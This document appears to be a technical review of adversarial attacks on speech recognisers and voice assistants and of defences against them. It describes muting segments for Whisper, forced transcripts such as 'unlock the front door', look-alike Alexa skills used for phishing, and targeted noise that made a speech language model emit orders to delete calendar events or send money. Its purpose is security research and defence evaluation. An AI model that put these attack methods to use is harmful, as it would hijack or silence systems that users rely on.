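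A single sound used on every recording cannot be tailored to the weak points of a particular sentence, so it usually does less damage. Xie and colleagues optimised one against wav2vec 2.0 and added it to three seconds of each recording at 20 dB. It raised WER from 2% to between 10.0% and 18.5%, depending on where the three seconds fell. White noise of the same energy changed WER by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

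A universal sound can do much more damage if it exploits how a decoder stops. Whisper ends every transcript with an end-of-text token. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) computed a 0.64-second segment that makes this token the most probable first output, so the transcript is empty. The segment goes before the speech and leaves it unchanged, so SNR is not a natural limit, and the researchers capped the segment's amplitude instead. Based on its spectrum, they expect it to sound something like brief static.

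They made a separate adversarial segment for each of eight Whisper models, up to the Medium size, and tested it on the noisier LibriSpeech recordings. Between 97.8% and 99.7% of the transcripts came out empty, giving each a WER of 100%. Without the attack, the smallest English model had a WER of 12.8%. The same segments produced empty transcripts for at least 92% of recordings from TED talks, BBC television and volunteers reading aloud, while a random segment had no effect. The attack failed mostly on long recordings, and even their transcripts lost many words. For Whisper Medium, the attacked transcripts of these recordings had a WER of 51% measured against the unattacked ones, mostly from deletions.

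The segments work much less well outside the conditions they were made for. When Raina and colleagues set Whisper Medium to translate into English instead of transcribing, its segment silenced only 10.5% of French recordings and 50.7% of German ones. In *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, Wong and Shen (2025) tested the two smaller English models on TED talks. Quieter and shorter segments still silenced the model they were made for, but a segment made for one model never silenced the other, and WER stayed near 35%, its level without an attack. That rate is surprisingly high for TED talks, so formatting differences may have inflated it. Raina and colleagues trained segments that work on several known Whisper models at once, but they think such segments are unlikely to work on a model not used in training.

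Newer and larger models resist the short segment but not a longer one. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2025) repeats the experiment on two recognisers that use an LLM as the decoder, again with the noisier LibriSpeech recordings. The table shows the share of empty transcripts.

| Length of segment | Qwen2-Audio, greedy | Qwen2-Audio, beam search | Granite Speech 3.2, greedy | Granite Speech 3.2, beam search |
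|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 seconds | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 1.6 seconds | 95.5% | 95.8% | 74.0% | 17.3% |
| 3.2 seconds | 100.0% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 46.0% |
| 6.4 seconds | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 81.1% |

A segment that fails to silence a model can still cause errors. The shortest segment raised Qwen2-Audio's WER from 6.6% to 22.1% with greedy decoding. Beam search gave Granite some protection, presumably because it keeps other candidates alongside the empty transcript, but the 3.2-second segment still raised its WER from 3.3% to 58.4%. Ma and colleagues attribute both models' resistance to their size, about nine times that of Whisper Medium. The models also differ from Whisper in design, so the comparison does not establish that size is the cause. Granite Speech 4.1 and Qwen3-ASR came later, and the study does not cover them.

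The same researchers trained segments to silence a model only for speakers of one gender or one language. They report that these attacks can also be highly effective. An operator would struggle to notice this fault because most transcripts would look normal.

### Speech that nobody has spoken yet

An attacker who wants to disrupt a live conversation cannot optimise a perturbation for the whole recording, because the speaker will have said the words before the calculation ends. The attacker also can't hear the speech clearly once the disturbing sound starts. A universal sound avoids these problems but is not tailored to what the speaker is saying.

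*Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage* (Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick, 2021) proposed a predictive attack, in which a trained network uses the sound so far to forecast the perturbation that will do the most damage a moment later. As the speaker continues, the network moves its window forward and forecasts again. Under real-time conditions, the attack disrupted DeepSpeech 3.9 times as much as the alternatives tested by WER, and 6.6 times as much by CER.

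Xie and colleagues' generator, described earlier, also uses an LLM's prediction of the upcoming words. In its best result, it took in one second of audio and raised wav2vec 2.0's WER on clean LibriSpeech recordings from 2.05% to 35.63% at 20 dB.

That figure applies only if the perturbation is ready as soon as listening ends. On a data-centre graphics processor, the system took 0.66 seconds on average, nearly all of it for the LLM. The researchers also tested delays of half a second and one second, and only the one-second delay leaves enough time for this processing. The table averages their results over listening times of one, two, three and four seconds. The clean WER was about 2% throughout.

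| Attack | Information used | No delay | 0.5 s delay | 1 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | Sound so far and predicted words | 27.9% | 19.2% | 17.0% |
| Same network without text | Sound so far | 15.6% | 17.1% | 14.2% |
| Neural Voice Camouflage, adapted | Sound so far | 6.1% | 5.0% | 6.4% |
| Universal perturbation | Nothing about the recording | 13.8% | 13.9% | 12.2% |
| Gradient ascent | The whole recording | 14.2% | 13.6% | 12.8% |

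With a realistic delay, predicting the words adds about three percentage points to what the same network achieves from sound alone, compared with 12 points with no delay. Even the three-point gain is uncertain, because each setting used a newly trained generator and the results vary erratically between settings. With three seconds of listening, for instance, the word-prediction attack reached 21.2% at a half-second delay but only 11.3% at a one-second delay. A faster language model would shorten the delay, so the zero-delay column may become more relevant.

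The low figures for Neural Voice Camouflage come from a version that Xie and colleagues rebuilt for a different recogniser and a different limit on the perturbation. The original method may do better under the conditions Chiquier and colleagues designed it for.

The WER for a whole recording understates the damage within the three seconds that the attack covers. In the setting with the 35.63% result, the median WER was 93.3% for utterances of 6 to 15 words and 27.2% for longer ones. The choice of data matters even more. Common Voice clips last 5.3 seconds on average, and wav2vec 2.0 has a WER of 26% on them even without the attack. On this dataset, the same generator raised the WER of the median clip by 183 percentage points.

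### Why full knowledge appeared to lose

In the setting where word prediction reached 35.63%, gradient ascent with the whole recording reached only 17.01%, so it must have missed better perturbations.

The search was modest, taking 40 plain gradient steps for each recording without the momentum or changing step size that stronger versions use. The generator was trained for about 28,500 steps to disrupt this particular recogniser, and it could apply what it had learned to every new utterance. Both attacks could alter only the same three seconds, so the comparison was fair in that respect.

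Other results in the same study confirm that the gradient-ascent baseline was weak, although Xie and colleagues present it as a ceiling for gradient-based attacks. The universal perturbation, which uses no information about the recording, did more damage than gradient ascent in three of the 12 settings, and the network without text did so in eight. Nafez and colleagues ran their 50-step attack with momentum on a multilingual version of wav2vec 2.0 and raised WER on Polish from 18.8% to 102.0% at 27 dB, which allows only a fifth of the energy of a 20 dB perturbation. They attacked entire recordings and a different version of the model, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but 17% looks low for an attacker with full knowledge.

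The generator's success may not depend on accurate prediction. In one version of the experiment, Xie and colleagues replaced the LLM's guess with the recogniser's own transcript of the coming three seconds, a near-perfect forecast. With no delay and one second of listening, the transcript produced a WER of 23.53%, well below the 35.63% from the guess. At a one-second delay, the transcript did slightly better, averaging 18.1% against 17.0% for the guess. They conclude that having some text helps, but that it need not match what the speaker goes on to say. The network's design also matters, since three other designs with the same inputs reached only 22% to 28% in the setting that gave the best result.

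The study is good evidence that a generator can disrupt live speech without hearing it first, but it isn't evidence that guessing the words works better than knowing them.

### Through a loudspeaker and a room

All the measurements so far, apart from some of those in *Neural Voice Camouflage*, come from perturbations added directly to audio files. A perturbation that has to travel through the air reaches the recogniser in a different form. If the loudspeaker plays the signal s, the microphone picks up roughly

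r[t] = Σₖ h[k] · s[t − k] + n[t],

where n is background noise and h, the impulse response, lists the strength of the direct sound and of every echo by its delay k.

Room echoes break up the precise pattern that an adversarial perturbation depends on, whereas recognisers learn to cope with the distortion that echoes cause in speech. Suppose a wall reflects the sound at half its amplitude along a path 3.4 metres longer than the direct one. The echo arrives 10 milliseconds late, or 160 samples at the usual 16 kHz sampling rate, so the microphone picks up s[t] + 0.5 · s[t − 160], where s is the direct sound. At 100 Hz, the echo is in step with the direct sound and raises the amplitude to 1.5 times its original value. At 150 Hz, it is exactly out of step and halves the amplitude. These peaks and dips repeat up the spectrum, and a real room has thousands of echoes.

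Loudspeakers and microphones reproduce some frequencies weakly, and background noise can drown out a very faint perturbation. The recogniser also cuts the sound into windows, and the attacker cannot know where in the perturbation each window will begin. If the speech comes from a person and the perturbation from a loudspeaker, their relative volume and timing change with the positions of both.

An attacker can prepare for room acoustics by simulating many rooms and optimising the perturbation for all of them together. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, simulated more than 700 rooms and summed the losses across them at every step. He also simulated random time shifts and the equipment's limited frequency range, and penalised any part of the perturbation that the speech would not mask. He then played each result ten times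 through a portable loudspeaker and recorded it with a laptop's built-in microphone.

His attack was targeted, so a lower WER in the table means a more successful attack.

| Simulated during optimisation | Exact matches in ten plays | WER against the attacker's text |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms, equipment and time shifts | 4 | 9% |
| Rooms and time shifts | 2 | 20% |
| Rooms and equipment | 1 | 24% |
| Equipment and time shifts | 0 | 87% |

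Simulating rooms was clearly essential. The differences between four, two and one exact matches are too small to rank the other two measures with confidence, although the WER figures suggest the same order.

The attack worked better with the masking penalty, even though the penalty should have weakened it by making the perturbation fainter. Without the penalty, the full simulation produced no exact matches and a WER of 44%. Protopopov credits the penalty for the improvement, but the optimisation also ran for 11.5 hours with it and one hour without it, so the longer search may account for some or all of the gain. Listeners could still hear the perturbation as noise, and he stopped trying to hide it further because the computing time needed grew so steeply.

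An untargeted attack through the air should be easier than a targeted one, because a perturbation that fails to produce the attacker's text may still ruin the original words. Protopopov's figures do not measure this effect. Chiquier and colleagues report that their untargeted method still worked over physical distances in realistic surroundings. Both studies used recognisers that are now several years old, and Xie and colleagues leave tests through the air to future work. There is therefore much less evidence for an attack on a current recogniser across a room than for an attack on a file.

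### Protective uses

Some of this research aims to protect speakers. Chiquier and colleagues designed their system to stop software from transcribing a private conversation while the people in the room keep talking. Raina and colleagues suggest that a muting segment could protect recordings sent over a network, though they acknowledge that the same segment could hide hate speech from automatic moderation.

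*VSMask* (2023) uses the predictive method against voice cloning, in which software imitates a person's voice from recordings. The system adds a perturbation to live or stored speech to interfere with the imitation. WER doesn't measure its success, because the perturbation has to obscure whose voice it is and can leave every word intelligible.

Protection is harder than attack in one respect, because an attacker can choose a single recogniser and optimise against it, while a person protecting a conversation does not know which recogniser an eavesdropper will use. The eavesdropper can also keep the recording and try another model later. The perturbations that Xie and colleagues made for wav2vec 2.0 would have given almost no protection against an eavesdropper using Whisper-small.

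## How an attacker can change the command a system extracts

An attacker who wants to ruin a transcript benefits from every wrong word, but an attacker who wants to open a smart lock may need to change only one. If somebody says "lock the front door" and the recogniser outputs "unlock the front door", one of the four words is wrong. The WER is only 25%, but the command is reversed. If somebody says "please could you lock the front door now" and the recogniser outputs "lock front door", five of the eight words are missing. The WER is 62.5%, but the door still locks, so an attacker who chose the result with the higher WER would fail to open it.

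### Aiming at an intent

The attacker's real aim here is to find the perturbation δ that

maximises P(k | x + δ), subject to size(δ) ≤ ε,

where k is the intent the attacker has chosen, such as unlocking the door. An untargeted attacker maximises WER under the same limit and doesn't care which wrong words appear. In a cascade, the intent depends on the transcript W, so

P(k | x + δ) = Σ_W P(k | W) · P(W | x + δ).

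The table compares two perturbations of "lock the front door", with invented probabilities.

| Transcript | WER | Resulting intent | Probability under perturbation A | Probability under perturbation B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lock the front door | 0% | Lock | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| unlock the front door | 25% | Unlock | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| luck the fund or | 75% | None | 0 | 0.7 |

Perturbation B has an expected WER of 55%, against 15% for A, but the probability of the unlock intent is only 0.1 under B, compared with 0.6 under A. Many cascades pass on only the most probable transcript. In such a cascade, A causes the system to unlock the door, while B causes it to ask for the command again.

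An attacker also has more transcripts to choose from when the target is an intent rather than an exact sentence. "Open the front door" and "unlock front door please" would probably work as well as "unlock the front door", as long as the slot still names the right door. An attacker who only wants to stop the door from locking has even more options, because any transcript that leads to another intent, or to none, will do.

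### Forcing a chosen transcript

The best-known targeted attack aims at one exact transcript, which is a stricter goal than an intent. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, looked for the δ that

minimises |δ|² + c · L(x + δ, t),

with a cap on the largest sample of δ. The first term is the energy of the perturbation. In the second, L is the CTC loss for t, the text the attacker wants, so this term falls as the recogniser gives that text a higher probability. The constant c sets the balance between the two. If it is too low, the recogniser keeps the original words, and if it is too high, the perturbation is louder than necessary.

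Carlini and Wagner had full access to DeepSpeech. For each of 100 Common Voice recordings, they chose ten wrong sentences at random and altered the recording to make DeepSpeech transcribe each one. Every attempt produced the exact text. On average, the perturbation's peak was 31 dB below the recording's, or about 1/35 of its amplitude. In 95% of cases the gap was between 15 and 45 dB, and at 15 dB the perturbation's peak is more than a sixth of the recording's. The paper's phrase "nearly inaudible" therefore describes the better results. When Qin and colleagues later played this attack to listeners, two thirds heard background noise.

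The original recording did not have to contain speech. Perturbations about 20 dB quieter than the music made DeepSpeech transcribe clips of classical music as the chosen sentences. Carlini and Wagner could also make it output nothing for a spoken sentence, or write 50 characters per second of audio, its maximum. Each extra character in the target made the perturbation about 0.1 dB louder, and one perturbation took about an hour to compute on a single graphics processor.

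They then replaced CTC loss, which keeps pushing every letter towards the target even when it is already right. The new loss measures only how far the highest-scoring wrong letter leads the wanted one, and drops to zero once the wanted letter is ahead. This lowered the average perturbation to 38 dB below the recording. However, the results were reliable only against greedy decoding. Beam search often produced text close to the target but not identical.

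The basic method has carried over to newer models. Protopopov attacked wav2vec 2.0 using CTC loss towards a chosen text, with a masking penalty in place of the energy term. For models that write one token at a time, an attacker can use the probability of each token in the chosen text instead. The letter-by-letter refinement does not apply directly to such models, because they don't assign a label to each moment of sound. These attacks still require the model's parameters.

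The perfect success rate applied to audio files, and Carlini and Wagner did not test playback through a loudspeaker. In Protopopov's room, the best perturbation produced the exact text in four plays out of ten. Counting only exact matches may understate the danger, because the six failed plays had an average WER of only about 15% against his chosen text, and a system that tolerates small errors might have acted on some of them. An attacker can also play the audio more than once. If each play had an independent 40% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in three plays would be 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. The real chance may be lower, because whatever spoils one play in a given room may also spoil the next.

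### Whether similar-sounding commands are easier targets

An attacker with full access to the system can choose a target phrase that sounds nothing like the original. Carlini and Wagner's attack reached sentences chosen at random, whereas they report that the earlier Houdini attack could reach only phrases that sounded like the original. Similarity might still reduce the noise required. Turning "lock" into "unlock", for example, ought to take a smaller change than turning it into "play some jazz", but they did not measure this.

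In *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025) ran a similar attack on DeepSpeech with 109 speakers and 16 target texts. They tested whether speaker-recognition software would still match the altered recordings to the original speaker. The last column below shows the share that one such system matched correctly, at a setting that wrongly accepts 0.1% of other speakers.

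| Target text | Speakers with results | Matched to the right speaker |
|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 109 | 100% |
| "open the door" | 109 | 100% |
| "call emergency services" | 109 | 97% |
| "the quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog" | 109 | 91% |
| "glib jocks quiz nymph to vex dwarf" | 95 | 84% |
| A 19-word sentence about a wizard | 81 | 44% |
| A 17-word sentence of technical terms | 47 | 68% |

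The number of speakers falls for the harder texts, probably because the attack failed for the rest, although the paper gives no reason. Length cannot fully explain the difficulty, since the sentence about the fox is longer than the one about the jocks. Unusual runs of consonants may also make a target harder. Dar and colleagues conclude that targets rich in vowels preserve the speaker's identity better than those full of sounds such as "s" and "sh", but their longest sentences also have the densest consonants, so the effects of length and consonants are hard to separate.

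These results don't show whether a target is easier to reach when it resembles the original speech. Testing that would require comparing the noise needed for targets of equal length, some close to the recorded sentence and some far from it. A check on who is speaking would probably accept a recording of the owner altered to produce a short command such as "open the door", because every speaker's voice in the study still matched after the alteration.

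### Look-alike voice applications

An attacker can also misdirect a command without altering any sound. Amazon's Alexa runs third-party voice applications, called skills, which users open by name. Since 2017, users have not had to enable a skill before using it. If Alexa regularly mishears a skill's name, an attacker can publish another skill under the misheard name to receive users who asked for the original. The attacker does not need to have access to the recogniser or be near the victim.

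Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2018), in *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa*, first measured how predictable Alexa's errors were. They took 11,460 recordings of 60 Americans saying single words and sent each recording to Alexa 50 times. Alexa transcribed 68.9% correctly. For 24 of the 188 words, it was wrong more than half the time, and more than half of its errors were the same wrong word. Eight of these errors were homophones, such as "sail" and "sale". Ten differed from the spoken word by one phoneme, such as "dull" and "doll". Most of the others were split compounds or had no clear explanation.

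They next tested whether such errors could redirect a request. Using half the speakers, they found 27 words with a predictable error and built a pair of skills for each, one with the right name and one with the misheard name. They then played requests from the other 30 speakers. The wrong skill opened at least once for 25 of the 27 pairs, and more than half the time for 18 of them.

| Skill requested | Look-alike skill | Look-alike opened |
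|---|---|---|
| Coal | Call | 100% |
| Sail | Sale | 95.0% |
| Luck | Lock | 81.9% |
| Wet | What | 62.1% |
| Bean | Been | 17.8% |
| Boil | Boyle | 0% |
| Loud | Louder | 0% |

"Louder" failed because it is a built-in command that made Alexa raise the volume. "Boyle" failed even though Alexa had almost always transcribed "boil" as "Boyle" in the earlier test. Errors in plain transcription therefore do not fully predict which skill will open. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the rates for some pairs were high because Alexa was choosing among skill names rather than all possible words.

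Some errors affected one group of speakers much more than others. A skill called "Feed" opened for 59.0% of requests for "Fade" from speakers in the Mid-Atlantic region, compared with 14.7% overall. Of 23 look-alike skills aimed at a region or gender, 18 had a significantly different success rate in the intended group. An attacker could therefore target a group of speakers without knowing who its members are.

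Attackers also don't need recordings of every word. Kumar and colleagues used the errors on their 188 words to work out which phonemes Alexa confuses, then predicted errors for 12,869 new words. The predictions were right for 3,606 of them (28%). They estimated that 72.5% of skill names in the store were vulnerable to this kind of attack, but could not verify this. The accuracy on new words suggests that many of the predicted confusions would not occur.

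The researchers ran all the tests in a private developer environment, so the results give little evidence of how often real users would reach a malicious skill. The skill store already contained 381 pairs of confusable names. One reviewer of "Phish Geek", a skill about the band Phish, complained of hearing facts about fish. There was no evidence that anyone had chosen the confusable names to deceive users.

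Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Security Risks of Voice-Controlled Third-Party Skills*, tested the idea in the public store and also exploited polite or casual wording. Alexa and Google Assistant chose the skill whose name matched the longest part of the request, so "open Capital One please" could open a skill named "Capital One Please" instead of the bank's. In a survey of 156 owners of Amazon and Google speakers, most said they used natural phrases such as "play some sleep sounds".

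The team published four harmless skills that imitated a popular one, "Sleep and Relaxation Sounds". In a month, more than 2,699 users opened them and gave 21,308 commands. Some of the commands made sense only for the original skill, which is good evidence that some users had opened the wrong one. Others may have opened the new skills on purpose, so the total may overstate how many users were misdirected. Users also gave commands to stop or to switch to another skill. A malicious skill could respond to such a command as if it had closed, then keep running while the user speaks to what seems to be another application.

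A redirected request can lead a user to give an attacker their password. In a follow-up article, Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2019) described a look-alike of American Express's Alexa skill that could show users a login prompt on their phones almost identical to the real one. In their tests, Alexa opened the look-alike instead of the real skill every time.

### Wording that leads to the wrong intent

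People also get names and commands slightly wrong, and a perfect transcript does not help if the user said "truth" instead of "true". Zhang, Xu and colleagues studied these errors in *Life after Speech Recognition* (2019) using LipFuzzer, a program that generates plausible variations of a command and checks whether the assistant still responds correctly.

The researchers first asked 40 people to repeat the names and commands of popular Alexa skills from memory. Of 312 usable recordings, 119 (38%) did not lead to the intended skill or function. One person, for example, turned "Airport Security Line Wait Times" into "Airport Security Line Waiting Time". To separate wording from pronunciation, the researchers had transcribers write down what people had said, then played the same words to Alexa in a clear synthetic voice. Of the 109 commands on which two transcribers agreed, 84 (77%) still failed.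 In most cases, the fault therefore lay in how the system interpreted the words rather than in how it recognised them.

LipFuzzer generates such mistakes automatically from 498 rules about how people misspeak, covering sounds, vocabulary and grammar. The probability of each change comes from recordings of real speakers, and the program discards unlikely changes. With this filter, 59.5% of the variations it produced caused a failure, compared with 37.7% for the initial version. It generated 9.6 variations per command, while sixty people with some technical background, asked to imagine what users might say, came up with 2.1.

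The researchers then applied it to both companies' stores.

| | Amazon Alexa | Google Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Applications examined | 32,892 | 2,328 |
| With at least one generated variation | 26,790 (81%) | 2,295 (99%) |
| Sample tested with a real assistant | 1,000 | 200 |
| Sample classed as vulnerable | 71.5% | 29.5% |

The last row is less serious than it seems, because an application counted as vulnerable even if the assistant merely replied that it could not find the skill. An attacker could exploit that failure by registering the missing name, but the failure itself is not a hijacking. Google Assistant always tolerated small deviations in wording, while Alexa did so only after the user had installed a skill, which may explain part of the difference. The test also missed some failures because it treated silence, which was particularly common with Google's applications, as harmless.

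In a small demonstration that came closer to a real attack, the researchers published a skill called "The True Bank Skill" and four imitations with names that LipFuzzer had generated, such as "The Truth Bank Skill". They showed 30 people the correct commands and recorded them speaking. Three of the four imitations opened at least once, which shows that people do make the predicted mistakes, but not how often.

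### What Amazon and Google changed

Both companies acknowledged the findings of Zhang, Mi and colleagues, and Kumar and colleagues disclosed theirs to Amazon. In 2019, they wrote that Amazon still did not seem to compare the sound of new skill names with existing ones, but they based this on the 381 confusable pairs, which came from a list of skills compiled in December 2017.

After other researchers built skills that phished and eavesdropped on users, Amazon announced measures to detect and remove such skills. *Dangerous Skills Got Certified* showed that skills that broke Amazon's policies could still pass its review.

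Amazon's developer guide *Choose the Invocation Name for a Custom Skill* states that developers cannot change the name users say for a skill once Amazon has certified and published it. This stops an attacker from passing review under a harmless name and then switching to a look-alike, but not from submitting the look-alike for review. It is unclear whether the research on look-alike skills prompted any of these measures. The success rates above date from 2018 and 2019 and may not apply to today's assistants.

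### Commands people cannot hear or recognise

Other attacks play the assistant a command that people in the room do not notice. Some distort synthetic speech until listeners hear only noise but the recogniser still recognises words, and others embed a command in a song. Ultrasonic attacks use sound too high for people to hear and rely on an imperfection in microphones that can convert part of it into frequencies the recogniser uses. Distance was a major limit in early work. Zhang, Xu and colleagues note that one attack with distorted speech failed beyond 3.5 metres, and Zhang, Mi and colleagues give a range of 1.75 metres for an ultrasonic attack.

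### Attacks on speech language models

Against a speech language model, an attacker can aim at the output without first producing a false transcript. In July 2025, Sadasivan and colleagues, whose untargeted attack on Qwen2-Audio appeared earlier, also tested a targeted one. With full access to the model, they looked for a noise x that

maximises p(t | x, s), subject to |xᵢ| ≤ ε for every sample,

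where t is the text they wanted the model to output and s is the written prompt. The noise was the entire input. Nobody was speaking, and the prompt was empty.

They chose three texts: the greeting "Hey Qwen" on its own, the greeting with an order to delete the user's calendar events, and the greeting with an order to send somebody money. For each text they made noises lasting two and four seconds, with the amplitude capped at 1% or 10% of the maximum, and sampled ten outputs per noise. All 120 outputs matched the chosen text exactly. The outputs came from only 12 noises, so the result is stronger evidence that each noise worked reliably than that the attack works for any command.

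A match also meant only that the model produced the text. The model could not change a calendar or send money, and the test did not include a wake-word detector or a password check, as the researchers acknowledge. An assistant built on the model might treat such text as a request, repeat it to the user or ignore it.

The team then played four-second noises, capped at 10%, from a Chromebook's loudspeaker, recorded them on an iPhone 15 and gave the recordings to the model. Success depended on which distortions they had simulated while optimising the noise.

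| Distortions simulated | Outputs that matched |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Time shifts | 0% |
| Time shifts and background noise | 0% |
| Time shifts and missing frequency bands | 70% |
| All three | 100% |

Simulating missing frequency bands clearly made the difference. A further test used a system instruction to ignore background noise, but the noise for "Hey Qwen" still worked every time.

The 100% success rate is not directly comparable with Protopopov's four successes in ten. Protopopov recorded ten separate plays, while Sadasivan and colleagues varied the model's random choices over ten outputs. He also had to override existing speech, and he penalised audible noise, whereas Sadasivan and colleagues only capped its amplitude. They report no listening test, so people nearby might well notice noise at the 10% limit.

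The researchers also used the same equipment to disrupt real requests, playing an untargeted noise alongside 25 LibriSpeech recordings and sampling four outputs for each. In one case, a sentence about Peter crouching in the front seat became "Peter, look at the front of this dino." They measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to its own output. Perplexity averaged about 1 for clean speech, 3 with random noise and 14 with the optimised noise. The optimised noise evidently made the model much less certain, but perplexity does not measure how many spoken commands would have failed.

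Protopopov's 2026 experiment ended with a transcript and the Qwen2-Audio experiment ended with a line of text, so neither measured what a complete voice agent would do. An agent has to activate, understand the request, choose the right software tool and fill in the details, and it may ask for confirmation. If three of these steps each succeeded 70% of the time, independently, only 34% of attempts would get through all three. Even the best agent in the *τ-Voice* tests failed at most legitimate requests under realistic conditions, and an attacker's command could fail for the same reasons. But opening a door is much simpler than the tasks in those tests, so an attacker might succeed at it more often.

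## Defences and how to test them

Most defences look good against an attacker who does not know about them. An adaptive attack, which the attacker optimises against the recogniser and the defence together, is a harder test. A defence can also raise WER on ordinary speech, which makes recognition worse for every user even if nobody attacks the system.

### Training on attacked speech

Adversarial training adds perturbed recordings, with their correct transcripts, to the training data. It looks for the model parameters θ that

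minimise the average over recordings of [ max L_θ(x + δ, y) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε ].

The maximum inside the brackets is the gradient-ascent attack described earlier, which the developer runs on each training recording. The minimum outside is ordinary training, in which the developer adjusts θ to lower the loss on the perturbed recording. The developer needs new perturbations as the model changes, which makes training slow. When Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper Medium on 30 hours of Polish, one pass through the data took 2.9 hours with adversarial training and 0.4 hours without. A few steps of gradient ascent only approximate the maximum, so the method doesn't guarantee that the model will resist perturbations the attack failed to find.

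Adversarial training cut the fine-tuned models' average WER from 92.6% to 42.8% under attacks built on the public models, but raised WER on clean audio from 16.4% to 20.3%.

### TransferBreaker

The same researchers' defence, TransferBreaker, focuses on the attacks that a private model derived from a public one is most likely to face. It has three parts.

The first defence is to train the private model on perturbations made against the public model, which stays fixed. For small perturbations, standard adversarial training lowers roughly L + ε Σ |gᵢ|, where L is the private model's loss on the original audio and gᵢ is the gradient of that loss for sample i. An attack on the public model moves each sample by ε in the direction sᵢ (+1 or −1) that raises the public model's loss, so training on it lowers only L + ε Σ sᵢgᵢ. This is easier, but it can leave the private model vulnerable to attacks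 that use its own gradients. For example, suppose a waveform has two samples, with private-model gradients of 3 and −3. If the public-model attack raises both samples, it changes the private model's loss by ε(3 − 3) = 0. An attacker who knew the private gradients would raise the first sample and lower the second, which would increase the loss by 6ε.

The second part holds the encoder's output steady by adding a penalty to the loss:

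penalty = (1/d) · ‖h_private(x + δ) − h_public(x)‖².

Here h is the encoder's output and d is the number of values in it. The penalty pulls the private encoder's output for perturbed audio towards the public encoder's output for clean audio. Because the public model stays fixed, the private encoder cannot reduce the penalty to zero by giving the same output for every recording. For Whisper Medium on Polish, adding the penalty to the other two parts cut WER under attack from 28.4% to 24.2%.

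The third part narrows the gap left by the first. A random half of the training perturbations are generated using a mixture of the two models' gradients. Over a ten-step search, the private model's share rises from 5% to 50%. The search therefore tends to find perturbations that harm both models, which are the most likely to transfer.

The complete training loss is L(x, y) + 4 · L(x + δ, y) + 2.5 · penalty. Training with this loss reduced average WER under attack from 92.6% to 27.8% and CER under attack from 48.3% to 9.0%. Clean WER was 18.9%, 2.5 percentage points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. For Whisper Medium, training took about 12 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, but the finished model runs at the usual speed.

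The defence is much weaker against attackers who copy it. They apply the same training method to the same public model, using their own recordings, and then attack the copy. The table gives WERs for Whisper Medium on Polish.

| Training | Clean | Attack on the public model | Attack on a copy of the defence | Full access to the private model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 9.6% | 86.7% | – | – |
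| Standard adversarial training | 12.9% | 44.0% | – | 57.0% |
| First part of TransferBreaker only | 11.0% | 22.4% | 57.6% | 65.8% |
| All of TransferBreaker | 12.0% | 24.2% | 44.1% | 57.5% |

Across six combinations of model and language, attacks on a copy produced an average WER of 43.1% with TransferBreaker and 45.0% with standard adversarial training, a difference of 1.9 points. TransferBreaker's lead on the same six combinations was nearly 14 points against the public-model attack. Most of its advantage therefore depends on the attacker not knowing about the defence or not imitating it.

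### Filtering and compressing the input

Processing the audio before it reaches the recogniser requires no retraining. A low-pass filter removes high frequencies, a denoiser removes sound it classifies as noise, and diffusion purification adds noise and then uses a generative model to reconstruct clean speech. Processing strong enough to destroy the perturbation tends to damage the speech as well. On Portuguese, Nafez and colleagues found that purification lowered Whisper Medium's WER under attack from 83.6% to 54.4% but raised its clean WER from 12.5% to 29.4%. A denoiser raised clean WER only to 14.2% but left WER under attack at 62.5%.

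Purification reduced accuracy much less on English audiobooks. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight defences on Whisper-small, including four kinds of adversarial training. They optimised every attack against the undefended model, so none was adaptive. The table gives some of the WERs.

| Defence | Clean | Plain gradient ascent | Gradient attack designed to transfer | Muting segment | Rebuilt speech |
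|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 61.1% | 78.8% | 99.5% | 75.4% |
| Adversarial training | 5.7% | 8.7% | 30.3% | 6.1% | 71.3% |
| Low-pass filter | 6.5% | 16.3% | 42.0% | 7.5% | 68.4% |
| Diffusion purification | 6.2% | 8.4% | 42.4% | 6.8% | 70.9% |

The last column shows the paper's own attack, which changes the internal features that a speech model extracts from the recording. A vocoder (a network that turns such features into sound) then rebuilds the speech. Because the attack adds no noise to the waveform, a defence designed to remove a faint added signal has nothing to remove, and WER stayed at 57% or higher with all eight defences. The attack is limited to a 10% change in the features, so the comparison with the other columns is not at equal SNR. The results still show that a defence can work well against one kind of perturbation and hardly at all against another.

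A weak test can make compression look like a better defence than it is. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) reports a faint perturbation that raised a small Whisper model's WER from 5.3% to 38.5%. Compressing the attacked audio as MP3 reduced the WER to 19.6%. Using Mimi instead, a codec that represents speech by entries from learned codebooks, reduced it to 8.9%. The perturbation harmed wav2vec 2.0 much less, and for that model MP3 did more damage than the attack, raising WER from 10.1% to 17.5%.

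An attacker who knows about the codec has to optimise through it. The codec replaces each vector with the nearest codebook entry, and a small change to the audio usually doesn't change which entry is nearest, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. A common workaround is to compute the gradient as if the codec left the audio unchanged. With this method, the attacked WER with Mimi was only 7.0%, although the attacker now knew about the codec and could use five times the amplitude. These advantages should not make an attacker weaker, so the low WER was a sign of a poor search rather than a strong defence.

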